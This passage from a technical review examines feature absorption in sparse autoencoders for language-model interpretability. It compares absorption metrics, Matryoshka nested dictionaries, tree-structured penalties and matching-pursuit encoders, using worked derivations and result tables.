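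The absorption rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity, as the theory predicts. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and a sparser one gains more from turning off the parent latent. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, using L1 penalties for both models and also TopK for Llama. They found absorption in all of them, so it is not specific to Gemma Scope or its JumpReLU design.

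The measure stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the letter from the word to the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word hardly affects the answer, even if a latent there has absorbed the letter direction. A rate near zero in later layers would therefore not show that absorption is absent.

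Chanin and colleagues think the measured absorption rate is probably too low even in earlier layers. It leaves out tokens on which the letter's own latent still fires weakly, and tokens on which two or more latents share the letter direction. In the simulations, this weak firing appeared as soon as feature strengths varied, so it is probably common in language models.

### A score without interventions

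Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, adapted the measure so that it works in every layer and includes partial absorption. Manual inspection had shown them that in some dictionaries most cases were partial, shared between several latents, or both. Instead of testing the effect on the model's answer, they measure how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If $p$ is the probe direction, and latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and unit decoder direction $d_i$, its contribution is

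$$c_i=f_i\,(d_i\cdot p).$$

They again find the main latents for a letter with the 0.03 rule. If the main latents contribute less than the activation's own projection onto $p$, the token's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{absorbing}c_i}{\sum_{absorbing}c_i+\sum_{main}c_i}.$$

Otherwise the score is 0. A dictionary's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the two-latent proof, the "animal" latent contributes $1-\delta$ on a dog and the "dog" latent contributes $\delta$, so the score on a dog is the absorbed share $\delta$.

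Both measures depend heavily on the 0.03 rule, because a latent that counts as part of a split can't count as absorbing. The table shows some worked cases, assuming the latents never fire on the wrong inputs and the probe direction is $v$.

| Dictionary | Absorption rate (2024) | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| A child with 2% of the parent's occurrences absorbs it fully | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A child with 20% absorbs it fully | 0 | 0 |
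| A child with 20% absorbs a third of it | 0 | 0.07 |
| No parent latent, 5 equally common children | 0 | 0 |
| No parent latent, 100 equally common children | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second row is the running example. Adding the "dog" latent to the "animal" latent raises F1 from 0.89 to 1, so both measures count "dog" as half of a split. When a single child absorbs the parent, the measures count this as absorption only if the child accounts for less than about 6% of the parent's occurrences. This is reasonable if the aim is to find holes that a researcher would overlook, since a probe with two latents easily finds "dog". But a low score doesn't show that a dictionary has a latent for the parent. The parent is equally absent in the last two rows, yet the measures go from 0 to almost 1 because the number of children differs.

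The published settings of the SAEBench score also count chance overlap with the probe as absorption. The method has a minimum cosine for absorbing latents, a minimum share that they must contribute and a maximum number of them. Karvonen and colleagues set these to −1, 0 and the size of the dictionary, which turns all three off, so every other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 60 unrelated latents with random directions, each as active as the main latent, would have positive contributions of about 0.5 in total, close to the 0.6 of a main latent like number 6510. Their negative contributions would roughly cancel this in the reconstruction, but the formula leaves those out. A token could therefore score about 0.45 without any absorption.

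Other papers use different settings for the test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows at most three absorbing latents and requires a cosine of at least 0.1. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries typically had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so this minimum would exclude some of them. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the score with an example in which the main latent misses three of a concept's ten tokens and other latents cover all three, for a score of 30%. This is the fraction of tokens the main latent misses completely, as in the original rate, rather than an average of shares. Absorption scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

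### Seven designs compared

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. As in the earlier study, absorption was worse in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The only design that hardly got worse with width was the Matryoshka autoencoder. Accidental overlap can't easily explain the trend with sparsity, because overlap should increase with the number of active latents, whereas absorption scores fell.

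Some of the extra absorption in wider dictionaries could come from incomplete training. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so each latent in a wider dictionary had fewer examples to learn from. However, the simulations don't suggest that absorption disappears with more training.

The standard ReLU autoencoder, which uses an L1 penalty, had the worst absorption of the seven designs. Gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, did worse than p-annealing, which gradually makes the penalty behave more like a count of active latents. This order fits the theory, since a pure count does not reward partial absorption. But the designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

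Reconstruction was a poor guide to absorption. Gated autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better than those trained with p-annealing but showed more absorption, and BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at low L0 but not the least absorption. A researcher who chooses a dictionary by reconstruction at a given L0 may therefore choose one whose general latents more often fail to fire when they should.

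Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the letter latents in the 2024 study became less precise as L0 rose. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparser dictionaries were often easier to interpret, and they suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise across their tests.

The results for Pythia-160M followed different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model is worse at representing concepts such as spelling. If so, the score partly measures the language model, since an autoencoder can't absorb a parent that the model barely represents.

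### Are animals like letters?

Karvonen and colleagues introduce absorption with pigs and mammals but test it only on letters, and animals may behave differently. The S part of "short" was small compared with the rest of its direction, which makes it easy to absorb under an L1 penalty. "Animal" could be a larger part of "dog", in which case absorbing it would reduce the penalty less. But dog and cat are common enough to have their own latents even in a modest dictionary, whereas many words starting with S are too rare. An "animal" latent could therefore lose most of its occurrences, while a letter latent may lose only a few words and still look intact.

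A model also rarely needs a word's first letter to predict the next word, but the prompts in these experiments require the model to name that letter. Whether a noun refers to an animal, however, affects which verbs and adjectives are likely in ordinary sentences. Showing by intervention that the model uses the S direction in a spelling prompt doesn't show that it uses an animal direction in a story about a dog.

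*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the first-letter test beyond spelling to families of concepts, but still relies on probes. It compares ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 with a design whose units are subspaces instead of single directions, at matched sparsity. It also uses a stricter definition of full absorption, in which the main latents must be inactive and one other latent must supply at least 40% of the projection onto the probe.

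A probe is a weaker standard for concepts than for letters. It is trained to separate the classes, so its direction can include anything that helps with that, not only the parent direction $v$. A probe for "animal" might use directions for fur, farms or pets. The SAEBench score would then count contributions from the latents for those concepts as absorption whenever the main latents fell short. Even for S, the main latent's cosine with the probe was only about 0.6. The original measure guards against this by testing the effect on the model's answer, but that requires a prompt with a single-token answer, which is harder to write for "animal" than for a letter.

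The evidence on semantic parents is therefore less direct. The interventions in HiPACE, for example, shifted the parent category's logit only slightly and did not separate the parent from its children. All these studies also use small language models. The largest in SAEBench is Gemma-2-9B, for which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated public dictionaries with up to a million latents.

### Detection, editing and circuits

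Absorption matters most for a detector that has to catch every case. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour and bias as examples. Suppose a general latent for deception fires on most test cases but misses one kind of deception that has its own latent. A researcher who inspects only the general latent's strongest activations will not see the gap, because the missed cases are not among them. Finding it requires labelled examples of that kind, which the researcher could also use to train a probe. Probes had a better F1 than the latents in every first-letter comparison.

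How well a single latent works as a detector depends on the task as well as the dictionary's width. Leask and colleagues tested probes that used one latent on eight data sets, including product reviews and languages. Accuracy rose with dictionary size on some data sets and not on others. A wide dictionary may split a concept that one task needs whole, but contain the specific latent that another task needs. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several widths for each task.

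Editing had similarly uneven results. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and activating another letter's latent. The edit often succeeded with the best dictionaries, which were in layers 7–9, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Narrower dictionaries worked better, with 75 to 150 active latents, more than the L0 at which the letter latents had their best F1. Absorption would produce such failures. On "short", the S latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and latent 1085 continues to contribute the S information. Chanin and colleagues did not check whether the tokens that resisted editing were the absorbed ones.

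Karvonen and colleagues removed unwanted concepts from a classifier by setting latents to zero. For most dictionary designs, this worked less well in wider dictionaries, whether they removed few latents or many, and they suspect that splitting or absorption is the cause. The result is weak evidence because they measured it with SCR, a score that sometimes ranked worse dictionaries higher in Chanin's simulations.

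Absorption increases the number of latents a researcher has to include in circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect later layers and the output. A spelling circuit would connect the letter S to latent 6510 for most words, to latent 1085 for "short", and to other latents for other absorbed words. A researcher who traced only a few S words might find latent 6510 every time and mistake it for the whole mechanism.

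## Nested dictionaries that must keep general latents

In a standard dictionary, absorption does not affect the reconstruction, because the child's latent supplies whatever the parent's latent leaves out. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, penalize absorption by requiring part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the child's latent.

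They number the latents and choose several sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary. The first $m$ latents form a prefix, and each prefix contains all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. If $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and the decoder bias, the loss is

$$\sum_{m}\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert^2 ,$$

plus an auxiliary term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. A latent in the smallest prefix affects every term of the sum, while the last latents affect only one. Training therefore tends to use the early positions for directions that help on many inputs.

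The prefix sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. In their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used fixed sizes, which scored slightly better. They enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations from the whole dictionary. Each prefix uses whichever of these belong to it, so the number of active latents is not set separately for each prefix.

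### Why absorption stops paying

Consider again the weights in the absorption proof, where the "dog" latent absorbs a share $\delta$ of the parent direction. Suppose that one prefix contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. On a dog, this prefix produces $(1-\delta)v$ instead of $v+r$, so its squared error is $1+\delta^2$. The 1 comes from the missing dog part and doesn't depend on $\delta$. The whole dictionary still reconstructs every input exactly. With an L1 penalty on the whole dictionary, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

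$$p_{11}\,\delta^2-\lambda\,p_{11}\,\delta,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \delta^*=\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Without the prefix, the best $\delta$ was 1 at any penalty. With the prefix, it is 0.05 at $\lambda=0.1$, so the "animal" latent fires on dogs at 0.95 instead of 0. The rate $p_{11}$ cancels, so rare and common children absorb the same share. The remaining absorption is no larger than ordinary shrinkage, since an L1 penalty alone lowers the activation for a feature of strength 1 to $1-\lambda/2$.

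This calculation extends the proof and does not come from Bussmann and colleagues. It assumes that $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal unit vectors, that features are fully on or off, that every dog is an animal, that the "animal" decoder stays at $v$, and that the sparsity penalty is applied only once. The next table relaxes some of these assumptions one at a time.

| Set-up | Best $\delta$ | At $\lambda=0.1$ |
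|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 1 | 1 |
| One prefix with the parent but not the child | $\lambda/2$ | 0.05 |
| The same, with the penalty also charged in the prefix | $\lambda$ | 0.10 |
| The same as row 2, with the prefix error weighted by 0.25 | $2\lambda$ | 0.20 |
| The same as row 2, with a parent part of length 0.1 | $5\lambda$ | 0.50 |
| Parent and child always in the same prefixes | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a limitation of fixed prefixes. The smallest prefix in the Gemma-2-2B experiments has 2,048 latents. If "animal" and "dog" are both common enough to be among them, no prefix contains one without the other, and the incentive for absorption is unchanged. With random prefixes, the protection depends on how often a prefix ends between the two latents, so a child placed directly after its parent can still absorb much of it.

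BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but a similar comparison applies. Keeping the "animal" latent active on a dog lowers the prefix error by 1 and uses one of the available activations. Absorption is worthwhile only if using that activation for another feature or input would reduce the total error by more than 1. In a standard dictionary, any reduction would be enough.

### A simulated tree and a dictionary for children's stories

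Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, where a child could be active only if its parent was. They trained a standard and a nested autoencoder, each with 20 latents and an L1 penalty. The nested one used ten prefixes per batch, nine of random length, and applied the penalty to every prefix, as in the third row of the table. When a child was active, its parent's latent fired in the nested autoencoder but not in the standard one. The nested autoencoder's decoder directions also closely matched the true features, with small components of related features left over.

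The simulation confirms that training can reach the solution the calculation favours. But it has as many latents as features and enough dimensions for all the features, so it doesn't test superposition or a shortage of latents.

They next studied a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They trained standard dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents and followed individual concepts from one size to the next. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in the 1,000-latent dictionary failed to fire on many occurrences of "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. Someone who looked only at that latent's activations could conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

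A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents with similar sparsity had a latent for female words without these gaps, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue. General and specific latents can therefore coexist in a large dictionary trained on a real language model, but this single selected example doesn't show how often the nested dictionary succeeds.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For a larger comparison, they trained nested dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The five prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They compared these dictionaries with the six other designs in SAEBench, trained on the same data in the same order. The table compares the nested design with BatchTopK, the most similar of the six. In the first three rows, an average of 40 latents are active per token.

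| | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Variance of the decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

The first two rows are more convincing together. The first-letter measures do not count a latent as absorbing if it belongs to a split, so a dictionary could get a low absorption rate by splitting each letter among several latents. The nested dictionary needed only one latent per letter on average, so splitting does not explain its low absorption rate.

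The last row comes from separate dictionaries with 36,864 latents. A meta-SAE can explain decoder directions well if they share many components, so Bussmann and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of less feature composition. They also found that decoder directions in the nested dictionary were less similar to their nearest neighbours. Neither result distinguishes composition from absorption. If "dog" absorbs "animal", the two decoder directions are $v+r$ and $v$, with a cosine of 0.71. Without absorption they are $r$ and $v$, with a cosine of 0. Less absorption would therefore lower both measures even if the dictionary contained just as many latents for combinations such as "red triangle".

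The sparse probing test used 35 classification tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. The nested dictionaries beat BatchTopK on it at every sparsity level, but beat all the other designs only at some levels. They scored best at every level on SCR and TPP, the two tests of concept removal. The SCR and TPP results deserve less weight than the first-letter results, because both tests gave misleading rankings in some of Chanin's later experiments, and SCR covers only two data sets.

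As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the nested ones improved or stayed level on almost all measures, averaged over three sparsity levels, while other designs often got worse. This would be expected if absorption and splitting are what harm wide dictionaries, since the extra latents in a nested dictionary can add detail without breaking up general concepts.

The advantage did not extend to models trained on chess and Othello, where the known features come from the state of the board. With at most 150 active latents, the nested dictionaries matched these features about as well as other designs did, and with more they did slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 latents is a large number for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions. That could explain why the nested dictionaries did worse with more active latents, but not why they had no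 advantage with fewer. In *SynthSAEBench*, by contrast, the known features form trees, and the nested design usually recovered them best. Nesting may therefore help mainly when the features form a hierarchy.

### What nesting costs

Absorption frees active latents to represent other features. A nested dictionary loses this advantage, so its reconstruction is unavoidably somewhat worse at a fixed L0. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions worsened about as much with the nested design as with competing ones, especially at higher L0. They suggest that the nested latents may capture more of what the model uses. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

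Most of the latents active on a token are general ones. In the nested dictionary of 36,864 latents, a token activated 32 on average, and 22 of these were among the first 2,304. Only about three were among the last 18,432, which make up half the dictionary. A researcher who mainly wants specific latents may therefore gain less from the extra width than they would expect from the dictionary's size.

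A calculation by Zhang and colleagues supports this. Once the parent has a latent, firing a child's specific latent reduces the error by $\alpha^2$, so under an L0 penalty it lowers the loss only if $\lambda<\alpha^2$. Whole-child latents can still do as well as the parent latent alone up to a higher penalty, $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$ for $k$ active children. A nested dictionary may therefore lose the differences between children at a lower penalty than a dictionary of whole-child latents would.

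They also acknowledge a gap in the argument that the smallest prefix learns the parent. In their artificial data, the average input contains all the children's specific parts as well as $v$, so the first latent aligns with the parent only under an additional assumption about symmetry, centring or training.

This gap is a form of hedging, because a small prefix is a narrow dictionary. In the running example, suppose that the first prefix has a single latent for all five animals and that their specific parts are orthogonal unit vectors. The best decoder for it is the average animal,

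$$v+0.2\sum_i r_i ,$$

which lowers the squared error per animal from 1 to 0.8. Its angle with $v$ is about 24°. The later latents can correct the difference exactly, but the "dog" latent then has to add $0.8\,r_{dog}$ and subtract 0.2 of each of the other specific parts. The leftover components in the simulated tree could have arisen this way. If the specific parts summed to zero, the average would be exactly $v$ and there would be nothing to correct.

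### Giving the small prefixes less weight

Since hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues multiply each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\sum_m \beta_m\big(\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert^2+\lambda S_m\big),$$

where $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty for that prefix. With all weights at 1 this is the usual nested design, and with only the last weight above zero it is a standard autoencoder. They call the intermediate version a balance Matryoshka SAE.

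In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, the best weight fell from 0.25 when the children were equally common to about 0.17 when they were not, and in the second case no single weight suited every child. They suggest learning separate weights for individual latents but have not tested this.

On Gemma-2-2B, most scores improved and absorption remained low when each prefix had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This gave the smallest of the five prefixes a weight of about 0.32.

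Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar change and rejected it. They weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, for example 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for prefixes containing 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary. This brought the model's predictions back to the level of BatchTopK but worsened absorption and SCR. The two results need not conflict, because the reductions differ in size. With their usual five prefixes, this rule would give the smallest about 0.06 (1/17) of the weight of the largest, far below 0.32. Moderately reducing the weight of small prefixes may remove more hedging than it adds absorption, while a large reduction may mostly bring absorption back. The two groups also used different prefix sizes and amounts of training, so only a direct comparison could confirm this.

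Bussmann and colleagues also tested a version that prevents errors in the larger prefixes from changing the latents in the smaller ones. This reduced absorption further at low L0, but sparse probing, SCR and the model's predictions got worse. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, the same change removed absorption, but the parent's latent showed clear hedging. Absorption can be too low, because removing all the pressure for it leaves nothing to counteract hedging.

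Changing the number of prefixes had a similar effect to changing their weights. Three prefixes gave better predictions than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five, but much worse predictions and less interpretable latents. These comparisons used 200 million training tokens, less than half as many as the main experiment, and the difference in predictions between nested and BatchTopK dictionaries shrank with longer training.

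### What the success says about the cause

These experiments are good evidence that the standard objective causes much of the absorption in language-model dictionaries. The nested and standard dictionaries were trained on the same data to reconstruct the same model's activations, and they had the same average L0, yet their absorption rates differed by a factor of ten. Absorption also increased when Bussmann and colleagues weakened the nested loss by using either fewer prefixes or smaller weights. Changing the loss could not have had this effect if the model had no usable direction for first letters, or if nearly all dictionaries had to break up such directions.

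Nesting keeps the sparsity constraint and adds reconstruction terms, so the results do not show that sparsity is the only cause of absorption. Sparsity can produce absorption when the objective is flat, meaning that all latents can always depend on one another. Partial absorption, which audits of public dictionaries have looked for, can still occur with nesting.

Nesting preserves general latents, but the language model may not use them. A small prefix, like any small dictionary, can learn the average of overlapping animal activations even if later layers only read each kind of animal separately.

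The direction of an "animal" latent learned in this way also depends on the autoencoder's training text. If 60% of the animals in the text were dogs, the average animal would contain $0.6\,r_{dog}$ instead of $0.2\,r_{dog}$. Two nested dictionaries trained on different text could therefore learn different "animal" directions for the same language model. A direction that the model's later layers use would not change with the autoencoder's training data.

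First letters are a partial exception, because earlier interventions had shown that Gemma-2-2B uses the letter direction when a prompt asks for spelling. A latent that fires whenever the letter probe does is therefore evidence about a variable the model can use. The concept-removal tests do not provide the same evidence for other parent concepts, because they measure how removing latents affects a separately trained classifier, not the language model's own answers.

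Comparing predictions comes closer to testing what the model uses, because the reconstructions are run through the rest of the model. The nested dictionaries explained less variance but preserved the predictions about as well at higher L0, so the lost variance had relatively little effect on the model's output. But this comparison gives one score for the whole dictionary, and the benefit could come from latents unrelated to hierarchies.

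### Use in public dictionaries

The largest public release to use nested training is probably Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. According to a web page on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* tools, the nested training helps the dictionaries "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

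*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire and how easily an automated system can interpret them, but not absorption. It lists as an open problem whether nested dictionaries help resolve feature splitting.

Researchers who use or extend nested dictionaries mostly rely on the earlier results. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies Gemma Scope 2, describes them as known to mitigate absorption, citing Bussmann and colleagues. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) bases the same claim on SAEBench's results for Gemma-2-2B, but adds that nesting does not fully resolve the flaws of sparse autoencoders. Neither paper reports an absorption rate for Gemma 3. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also use JumpReLU with an L0 penalty instead of BatchTopK, so the reduction in absorption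 from 0.49 to 0.05 may not carry over to them.

The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a smaller release that includes nested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The release's training lets the larger prefixes influence the smaller ones, and the post explains that some pressure towards absorption can offset hedging.

Gemma Scope 2 also penalizes latents that fire often, which may work against general latents. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty can eliminate all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. An "animal" latent active on 25% of inputs would be well above that limit, and it could reduce its penalty by not firing on some animals. Most concepts in ordinary text are rarer than this, so the conflict would mainly affect very general ones, such as parts of speech, which should also benefit most from nesting.

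## Dictionaries built as trees or fitted in sequence

A nested dictionary puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which general latent each specific one belongs to. Some designs build these links into the penalty or the architecture. Another design has no links but chooses latents in sequence, so each new latent explains only what the earlier ones left unexplained.

### A penalty on whole branches

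Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, learned dictionaries whose elements occupy positions in a tree. They wanted an element to contribute to an input only if all its ancestors did, and they encouraged this with a penalty that Zhao and colleagues had proposed in 2009. Each position in the tree defines a group, which contains that position and all its descendants. The penalty is

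$$\Omega(f)=\sum_g \omega_g\,\lVert f_g\rVert ,$$

where $f_g$ lists the activations in group $g$ and $\omega_g$ is the group's weight. The norm is either $\ell_2$, the length of the list, or $\ell_\infty$, its largest absolute value. If "dog" is a child of "animal" and the weights are 1, the groups are {animal, dog} and {dog}, and the $\ell_2$ version is

$$\Omega(f)=\sqrt{f_{animal}^2+f_{dog}^2}+|f_{dog}| .$$

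The activation of "dog" therefore counts twice, once in its own group and once in its parent's, which changes the calculation from the absorption proof. The table gives the penalty on a dog, with activation $v+r$, when every decoder direction has length 1 and the reconstruction is exact.

| Share $\delta$ absorbed | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent | L1 | Tree penalty, $\ell_2$ | Tree penalty, $\ell_\infty$ |
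|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The L1 penalty is lowest with full absorption, but both tree penalties are higher with full absorption than with none. The $\ell_2$ version is lowest with partial absorption, at $\delta\approx0.31$. Partial absorption doesn't lower the $\ell_\infty$ version, which counts only the larger activation in a group, so "animal" can fire on a dog without adding to the penalty as long as it does not fire more strongly than "dog".

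Both norms are convex substitutes for a simpler penalty, the number of groups with at least one active latent. This simpler penalty is 2 for a dog whether or not the "animal" latent fires, so turning that latent off does not reduce it.

This protection depends on "dog" staying below "animal". If a whole-dog latent were at the top of another tree, only one active group would contain it, and its penalty would be 1.41. That is less than the lowest penalty in either tree column, so a dictionary with five spare top positions could still replace the parent with five whole children. Lowering the child groups' weight, $\omega$, helps under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because the parent and specific part then have a combined penalty of $1+\omega$, which is less than 1.41 if $\omega$ is below 0.41.

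Jenatton and colleagues fixed the tree before training and learned only the dictionary element at each position. On natural image patches, training organised the elements within the tree, and they reconstructed the images better. On text documents, the method produced a hierarchy of topics. It solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds the latents in one pass through a trained encoder. The user must also choose the shape of the tree, which nobody knows for a language model.

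### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit is an older method from signal processing that needs no tree. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The residual $r_0$ starts as the whole activation, less a bias. If $d_j$ is the unit decoder direction of latent $j$, each step does the following:

$$j_t=\arg\max_j\; d_j\cdot r_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-(d_{j_t}\cdot r_t)\,d_{j_t}.$$

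At each step, the encoder picks the latent that best matches the residual, adds their dot product to that latent's activation, and subtracts the latent's contribution from the residual. It has no separate encoder weights. If the input is a dog and the dictionary has latents for $v$ and $r_{dog}$, one step removes the animal part and the other removes the dog part. The encoder removes the stronger part first, even if it is the less general one.

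Costa and colleagues connect this procedure with hierarchies through conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$ in a hierarchy, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

$$d_i\cdot d_j=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \ell(i)\neq\ell(j).$$

The definition lets concepts on the same level overlap but requires concepts on different levels to be orthogonal. It paraphrases the result Park and colleagues derived, that $v$ is orthogonal to $u_i-v$, the specific part of a child. A conditionally orthogonal dictionary therefore needs latents for these specific parts, not for whole children. The definition also goes beyond that result by requiring "animal" to be orthogonal to the specific part of every plant as well as every animal.

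Matching pursuit doesn't guarantee that successive latents are orthogonal. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen, because the algorithm has removed everything in that direction, but the next latent only has to match the residual better than the other latents do. If the dictionary contained a whole-dog latent with direction $(v+r)/\sqrt2$, its dot product with a dog would be 1.41, compared with 1 for the "animal" latent. The encoder would choose the whole-dog latent and finish in one step without using "animal". Matching pursuit can therefore use an absorbing dictionary as readily as any other.

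The absorbing dictionary reconstructs inputs less accurately when the strengths of their parts vary. Suppose a dog's animal part, along $v$, has strength 1.4 and its specific part, along $r$, has strength 1.6. After the encoder subtracts the whole-dog latent, the residual is $0.1(r-v)$. Neither that latent nor the "animal" latent has a positive dot product with the residual, so an error of length 0.14 remains. Separate latents for $v$ and $r$ would reconstruct the dog exactly in two steps.

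### Success on a small tree

For their synthetic test, Costa and colleagues adapted the 20-feature tree that Bussmann and colleagues had used. It had 11 top-level features, three of which had three mutually exclusive children each. These three parents were active on 20% of inputs, and each child was active on 20% of the inputs where its parent was active, so a parent often occurred without a child. Costa and colleagues also varied how much the directions of siblings overlapped.

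| Correlation between sibling directions | Matching pursuit | Standard ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact recovery | Absorption | Absorption in some runs, negative overlap between siblings |
| 0.3 | Exact recovery | Absorption, some sibling overlap recovered | Inconsistent, sibling overlap mostly lost |
| 0.6 | Hierarchy kept, sibling overlap partly recovered | Sibling overlap partly recovered | Sibling overlap lost |
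| 0.9 | Degraded, one child chosen per parent | Degraded | Degraded |

The standard autoencoders' absorption at zero correlation was partial.

Matching pursuit clearly did best, but the sequential choice may not be the reason. The other designs had to match the data's average of 1.36 active features. The matching pursuit encoder had no such target and continued until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of chosen latents stopped changing. It therefore gained little from absorbing the parent to use one fewer latent. It was also the only design with tied weights, and tying alone had removed absorption in Chanin and colleagues' four-feature simulation. A fair test of the sequential choice would use tied weights and the same sparsity target for every design.

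On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those in a standard one, but the latents it chose together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on children's stories, and interpret it as conditional orthogonality. But the algorithm would tend to produce this pattern with any data. Once it has chosen a latent, similar latents match the residual poorly, so it is unlikely to choose them next. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model under study has a hierarchy.

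Matching pursuit did less well in two larger comparisons. In *SynthSAEBench*, it recovered the features poorly. The version tested there always used a fixed number of steps, which restores the incentive to represent a dog with one latent. On GPT-2 small, it had more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Costa and colleagues did not present their design as better in general, and warned that it may not suit categorical structure, such as mutually exclusive kinds of animal.

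### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, instead gave each general latent its own dictionary. This design closely follows the geometry of $v$ and $u_i-v$, and Park and Veitch worked on both.

The top level is a TopK autoencoder. When latent $j$ is among its $k$ active latents, the autoencoder also maps the activation into a small subspace belonging to that latent. A second autoencoder there chooses a single sublatent, and another map returns the result to the full space. The reconstruction is

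$$\hat a=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j d_j+U_j\,g_j(V_j a)\Big),$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of the general latent, $V_j$ and $U_j$ are the two maps, and $g_j$ is the small autoencoder. The loss contains the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone. The second term gives the general latents a reason to reconstruct the activation themselves and not only switch on their sublatents.

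Absorption in a TopK autoencoder is caused by the limit of $k$ active latents, and sublatents don't count towards that limit. "Animal" with a "dog" sublatent therefore takes one of the $k$ places, the same as a whole-dog latent. The whole family then needs one top-level latent instead of five. A sublatent fires only when its general latent does, so a "dog" sublatent can't stop "animal" from firing.

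Absorption can still happen between two top-level latents, which form an ordinary flat dictionary. A further penalty in the loss encourages each top-level encoder direction to be at right angles to the other latents' decoder directions, in order to discourage redundant latents. But it doesn't discourage absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the "animal" encoder is $v-\delta r$ and the "dog" decoder is $r+\delta v$, and

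$$(v-\delta r)\cdot(r+\delta v)=\delta-\delta=0$$

for every $\delta$. The "dog" encoder, $r$, is also at right angles to the "animal" decoder, $v$. Absorption of this kind therefore satisfies the penalty perfectly. Muchane and colleagues themselves were unsure whether the penalty produced more meaningful latents, but found that it prevented most latents from going permanently silent.

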